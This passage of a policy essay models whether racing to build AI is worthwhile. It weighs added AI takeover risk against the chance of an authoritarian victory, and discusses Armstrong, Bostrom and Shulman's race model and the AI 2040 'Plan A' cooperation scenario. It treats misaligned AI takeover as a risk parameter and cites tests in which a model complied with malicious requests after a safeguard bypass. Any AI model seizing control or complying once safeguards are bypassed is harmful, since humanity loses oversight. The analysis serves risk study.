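Counting a takeover as 0 treats it as equal in value to extinction. But a misaligned AI might leave some people alive or create minds whose lives are worth living, and Davidson's note on human takeover suggested that some human dictators could be worse than an AI. A misaligned AI might also create suffering. If T is the value of a takeover as a share of V_D, the break-even loss is the earlier figure multiplied by (1 − T). When racing raises takeover risk from 20% to 30%, the break-even loss falls from 48% to 38% if T is 0.2, and rises to 57% if T is −0.2.

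This correction also solves the problem that L depends on where zero is set. In the earlier example, subtracting the 0.02 that alien civilisations would otherwise have produced lowered V_D to 0.08 and raised L from 60% to 75%. If a misaligned AI would take the same resources from the aliens and do nothing valuable with them, a takeover is worth −0.02, and the break-even loss rises from 48% to 60%. Both L and the break-even loss grow by a quarter, so the decision is the same. It depends on how much less valuable an authoritarian victory is than a democratic one, compared with how much less valuable a takeover is.

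In the model, an L above 100% can justify very large risks. A 1% chance of an extremely bad authoritarian future gave an L of 160% earlier, which would justify an extra 38 percentage points of AI takeover risk. With an L above about 290%, even a near-certain takeover would be better than caution, because caution leaves a 35% chance of something far worse than extinction. But a misaligned AI could also create an extremely bad future. If a takeover carries the same 1% chance of the same disaster and is otherwise worth nothing, the justified extra risk falls from 38 points to 17.

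### Who would build AI more safely

So far, the model gives developers in both states the same takeover risk under each policy. It also puts the chance that the authoritarian state builds the decisive system first at 35% without racing and 10% with it. If those chances hold but the takeover risk is 10 points higher with authoritarian developers than with democratic ones, the break-even loss falls from 48% to 41%, because an authoritarian win would then bring a greater risk of takeover as well as a worse use of the future. If the risk is 10 points lower with authoritarian developers, the break-even loss rises to 53%. If it is 40 points higher, the break-even loss falls to zero, and racing is worthwhile even if the two governments would use the future equally well.

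The case for expecting lower risk from China is that its government can order a project to stop. *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* opens with a question that makes this point. If governments eventually have to shut down profitable and popular AI projects for everyone's good, the person asking would not bet on the United States to do it.

Stopping a project also requires knowing that it is dangerous. A commenter in the discussion Tomás B. started argues that censorship would make the world less likely to learn about near misses and reckless decisions in China, and cites the suppression of information about the origins of COVID. Another replies that leading AI companies publish little in any country, so China and the US are equally opaque. That is fair about the companies' research, but American staff are freer to resign in protest or speak to journalists. An authoritarian government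 might therefore be worse at finding out that a project is dangerous, though it might be better at stopping the project once it knew.

*2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American AI company Anthropic, reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites American government tests in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Those tests measure protection against misuse by people, and a company could do well on them and still lose control of its AI. Anthropic also competes with the companies it criticises. Still, the evidence gives some reason to expect less caution from Chinese developers today. It is weaker evidence about authoritarian states in general, or about what China would do once its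 leaders saw AI as a threat to their own power.

### When the choice only changes the length of a lead

It would be extraordinary for any one policy to cut the chance of an authoritarian victory from 35% to 10%. Lengthening a lead by a few months, the more realistic choice described earlier, might change q by only one or two percentage points.

For small changes, each percentage point taken off q justifies up to

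(1 − p) × L / (1 − qL)

percentage points of extra takeover risk. With p at 20% and q at 35%, that is 0.08 points if L is 10%, 0.48 points if L is 50%, and 1.05 points if L is 90%. So a policy that cut q from 35% to 33% would justify about 1 point of extra risk at an L of 50%. Someone who accepted 10 points for it, on the grounds that an authoritarian victory would destroy half of the future's value, would be making a serious mistake.

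Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1% to 2%, while the United States starts with ten times as much computing power as China. If that is roughly right, abandoning those demands would do little to reduce q, and would be worthwhile only if it added almost no takeover risk.

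The objection is weakest if AI begins to automate its own development. A lead of a few months might then mean a large gap in capability, and losing half of that lead could change who wins. But progress that fast would probably also leave little time for safety work, so both p and q would be more sensitive to haste.

A lead can also reduce takeover risk. Forethought suggests that a country well ahead of its rivals could slow down, or stop and start, at the most dangerous stage without losing first place. Some ways of getting ahead, such as better security against theft and controls on chip exports, hold a rival back without requiring the leader to hurry. If such a policy lowers both p and q, it is worthwhile at any L above zero, so supporting it doesn't require an estimate of the loss.

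### What advocates of a lead have argued

Anthropic makes an argument of this kind. It wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, mainly by tightening export controls and preventing Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. It says a close race would push companies to release models without proper safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate. In the model's terms, Anthropic expects a bigger lead to lower both p and q.

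Whether p falls depends on what the leader does with the extra time. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, opponents of a 2024 Californian bill requiring safety tests warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". If politicians treat every safety measure as a threat to the lead, they will never use any of the extra time for safety, and the argument for having a lead becomes much weaker.

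Anthropic also denies that the race has a finish line, and expects a continuing contest in which either democracies or authoritarian regimes shape the rules. A calculation that assumes one decisive winner fits this view poorly. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no lead ever becomes decisive, and suppose the future would then be as good as after a democratic victory. This halves the effective values of q_R and q_N, and raises the break-even loss for 10 extra points of risk from 48% to 95%.

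Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for a democratic lead since at least 2024. According to Transformer, his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a coalition of democracies build AI quickly while restricting its rivals' access to chips. Under this plan, authoritarian states could liberalise in return for AI's economic benefits, or face a stronger military. After DeepSeek's releases in early 2025, he called export controls "even more existentially important", in a statement ChinaTalk quoted in its interview with him. In a January 2026 essay, he wrote that AI-enabled authoritarianism "terrifies" him and named AI companies themselves as the next tier of risk, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he also demanded in the essay that democracies use AI only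 in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

Aschenbrenner's proposal involves much more haste. He wanted the United States to build a trillion dollars' worth of computing and energy infrastructure. He argued that a healthy lead would leave a margin for safety work, but building that much would make AI arrive sooner, so the case for his plan depends on L much more than the case for export controls does.

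All three imply that L is positive, but none estimates its size. Anthropic says the transition to advanced AI is "less likely to go well" if authoritarian regimes set the frontier, which is compatible with an L of 5% or 95%.

ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of treating its beliefs about the contest as religious doctrine and ignoring contrary evidence. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and doesn't make it a threat to others. Amodei concedes that Chinese people would be the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression. It is reasonable to argue that authoritarianism doesn't make a country likely to invade others, but a state that never attacked anyone could still claim most of the reachable galaxies before others got there, and then govern everyone who ever lived in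 them.

### How a rival responds

So far, q_N and q_R have been fixed numbers, but a rival decides how hard to compete partly by watching what others do. Transformer reports that China's main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention artificial general intelligence, and that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the computing power needed to build it. The government's priority is to spread AI through the economy. On this evidence, q_N could be much lower than 35%. If q_N were 15% and q_R were 10%, the break-even loss for 10 extra points of takeover risk would be 200%.

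Racing could make an authoritarian victory more likely. If an American crash programme persuaded China to start one too, and q rose from 15% to 20%, no positive L could justify the extra takeover risk. But Anthropic says that Beijing has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips and is highly motivated to lead. Both accounts can be true, because a government can want the world's best AI industry without planning to build superintelligence. It could also change its plans quickly once the technology looked decisive.

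*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives the best-known formal model of such a race. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI will be safe. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e, called "enmity", is equivalent to L as that team sees it.

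Suppose two teams each know how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − d. Overtaking is then worth about s − d to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The follower will overtake if the first amount is larger, which happens when s is greater than d / e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most d / e, up to the maximum of 1, without being overtaken.

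With a lead of 0.3, the leader can be completely safe if the follower's enmity is 30% or less. At 50%, the leader's safety level falls to 0.6, so there is a 40% chance of disaster. At 90%, the chance is 67%. A high L therefore makes any given takeover risk more worth taking, but when rivals feel the same way about each other, it also makes the race more dangerous.

The paper gives all teams the same enmity, but in this two-team case the follower's enmity limits the leader's safety. So if the democratic state is ahead, how much safety it can maintain depends on how bad the authoritarian state thinks a democratic victory would be. Threatening to remove the authoritarian government would make the race more dangerous even if the threat were never carried out. A longer lead makes the race safer, since doubling the lead, d, doubles the safety the leader can maintain.

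Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that additional teams can increase the danger, and that teams can take greater risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. But teams in their model can't sign agreements. Under an agreement, teams could use the same information that helps them decide how much safety to sacrifice to check that nobody is cheating.

Newer work adds downsides of racing that their model leaves out. In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz separates four claims that racing advocates tend to conflate: (1) AI could give one superpower a decisive advantage over the world, (2) American dominance would be good (roughly, L is positive), (3) the United States could obtain this advantage soon enough, and (4) racing is its best option even after rivals respond. Someone who accepts a very high L can still reject racing because the third or fourth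 claim is false. Mateusz doubts the third, noting that the United States failed to achieve its aims in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far more powerful than its opponents, and that it has no comparable superiority over China.

Mateusz also describes *The Manhattan Trap*, a report by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, which argues that racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. If all states know that the first to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, a state that expects to lose has a reason to attack before its rival finishes. Racing also risks losing control of the AI, and could destroy the democracy it was meant to protect by concentrating too much power in the winning government.

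In the example where racing raises takeover risk to 30%, adding a 5% chance that racing starts a war that destroys all of the future's value would raise the break-even loss from 48% to 63%. If there is no war but racing makes a democratic victory worth 10% less, because the winning government is more likely to become a dictatorship, the break-even loss would rise from 48% to 78%. The second increase is larger because a democratic victory is the most likely result of racing, so lowering its value affects most of the value the state expects from racing.

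### Giving an authoritarian state a share

If a race is dangerous because a rival fears losing, promising that rival part of the future might reduce the danger. Forethought suggests that the United States could commit to sharing power and benefits after building superintelligence and to respecting Chinese sovereignty. If both sides could verify compliance by tracking computing power or researchers, China might agree to let the United States develop the technology alone. MacAskill argues that this offer would serve America's own interest, because 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing.

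That argument is persuasive about national self-interest, because a country with 80% of such abundance would have nearly everything its citizens could want. It is less persuasive about long-run value. On a linear theory, giving an authoritarian state a fifth of the galaxies loses 0.2L, the same as the expected loss from a one-in-five chance that it gets all of them. The agreement is still better if it lowers takeover risk.

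On other theories, the sure share and the gamble differ in value. If value saturates quickly, a guaranteed 80% gives the democratic state nearly everything worth having, so the agreement is much better. But on the theory that caps goods and bads separately, misery in a few star systems can do most of the possible harm. If the authoritarian fifth would contain that much misery and the democratic part almost none, the agreement makes the harm certain, while the gamble carries only a 20% chance of it.

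The most detailed proposal for cooperation is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the research group AI Futures Project. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, explained the plan's four principles in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026):

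- Governments prevent a sudden explosion in AI capability, to buy time.
- Developers make their AI research completely transparent.
- AI spreads widely, and other companies and countries can catch up with the leaders.
- Both sides can reverse the effects if the agreement fails, for example by destroying data centres built under it.

Under the plan, each country would regulate its own companies and check on the other countries. Kokotajlo's team considers this feasible because about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. Even if the plan went ahead, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

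That figure can serve as the model's takeover risk, although it may include other disasters. If the authoritarian state gets a fraction *a* of the future and value is linear in that fraction, the agreement is worth 0.85 × (1 − *a*L). The table compares the agreement with racing at a 30% takeover risk and a 10% chance of an authoritarian victory. The fractions in the table are illustrative and do not come from Plan A.

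| Authoritarian state's share | The agreement is better than racing if L is below |
|---|---|
| 20% | 150% |
| 35% | 66% |
| 50% | 42% |

The agreement lowers takeover risk by 15 points, so even someone who thinks an authoritarian state's share would be worse than empty space can accept giving it a fairly small share. Only someone who thinks L is moderate or low can accept an equal division.

These figures assume that the agreement lasts. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that AI 2040's own analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Suppose a 20% share is on offer, but there is a 48% chance that the agreement collapses into an even race with a 30% takeover risk. The agreement is then better than racing only if L is below 42%, rather than 150%. If collapse returned both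 sides to their original positions, the threshold would go back to 150%, which is why the fourth principle is so important. But it would be hard to achieve in full, because even if governments destroyed data centres, a rival would still know the research that everyone had published.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement also worries that if researchers remain free to share ideas, someone may publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Limits on giant data centres would then no longer help, so the commenter wants strict controls on research instead. Kokotajlo is open to that if there is enough political will, but warns that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

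Friedman's main objection is that a scenario meant to test a policy can't assume the political transformation the policy needs. He cites individual authors who give Plan A a 3% to 15% chance of happening, while Rodriguez and Cox report 5% to 20% for the plan or something like it. Low odds are a good reason not to rely on the plan but a weaker reason not to attempt it, since a failed negotiation does little harm if the democratic state keeps its lead in the meantime.

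Forethought is cautiously hopeful that governments could cooperate. Each would be tempted to speed up in secret, but each could probably detect the other doing so and respond, which makes cooperation easier than if they chose only once. Leaders who are already powerful also have little reason to want an economy that doubles every six months, because such rapid change could remove them from power. That applies to authoritarian rulers at least as much as to elected ones.

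The moral objection to such an agreement is that it could give a dictator permanent power over everyone who ever lives in his part of space. A race might give him that power over all of space, but the democratic state would not have agreed to it. Someone who values rights for their own sake could therefore refuse the agreement even if it had a higher expected value than racing. The terms could reduce this problem by requiring both sides to guarantee everyone certain basic rights, such as freedom from torture and freedom to leave. If this halved the loss in the authoritarian share, the 42% threshold for an equal division would rise to about 105%. The guarantee would have to be enforceable for as long as the agreement.

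The parties could also divide only some of the resources at first. According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, the plan's supplement on space considers distributing 10% of resources now, another 10% after a century and another 10% after a millennium. An authoritarian state with a 35% share would then start with permanent control of only 3.5% of the total. The essay proposes leaving even more open, by assigning the first 1,000 light-years now and each more distant region through a later competition or civic process. Delay would give an authoritarian government time to change, but the government might also use that time to make its rule permanent and then claim its share of every later round.

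A different kind of agreement would leave the division of the future undecided. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict large-scale AI training and dangerous research until development can proceed without catastrophic risks. Either government could sign without accepting the other's permanent rule over part of space. But the question of who leads would return when the restrictions ended, and by then either country might have a different kind of government.
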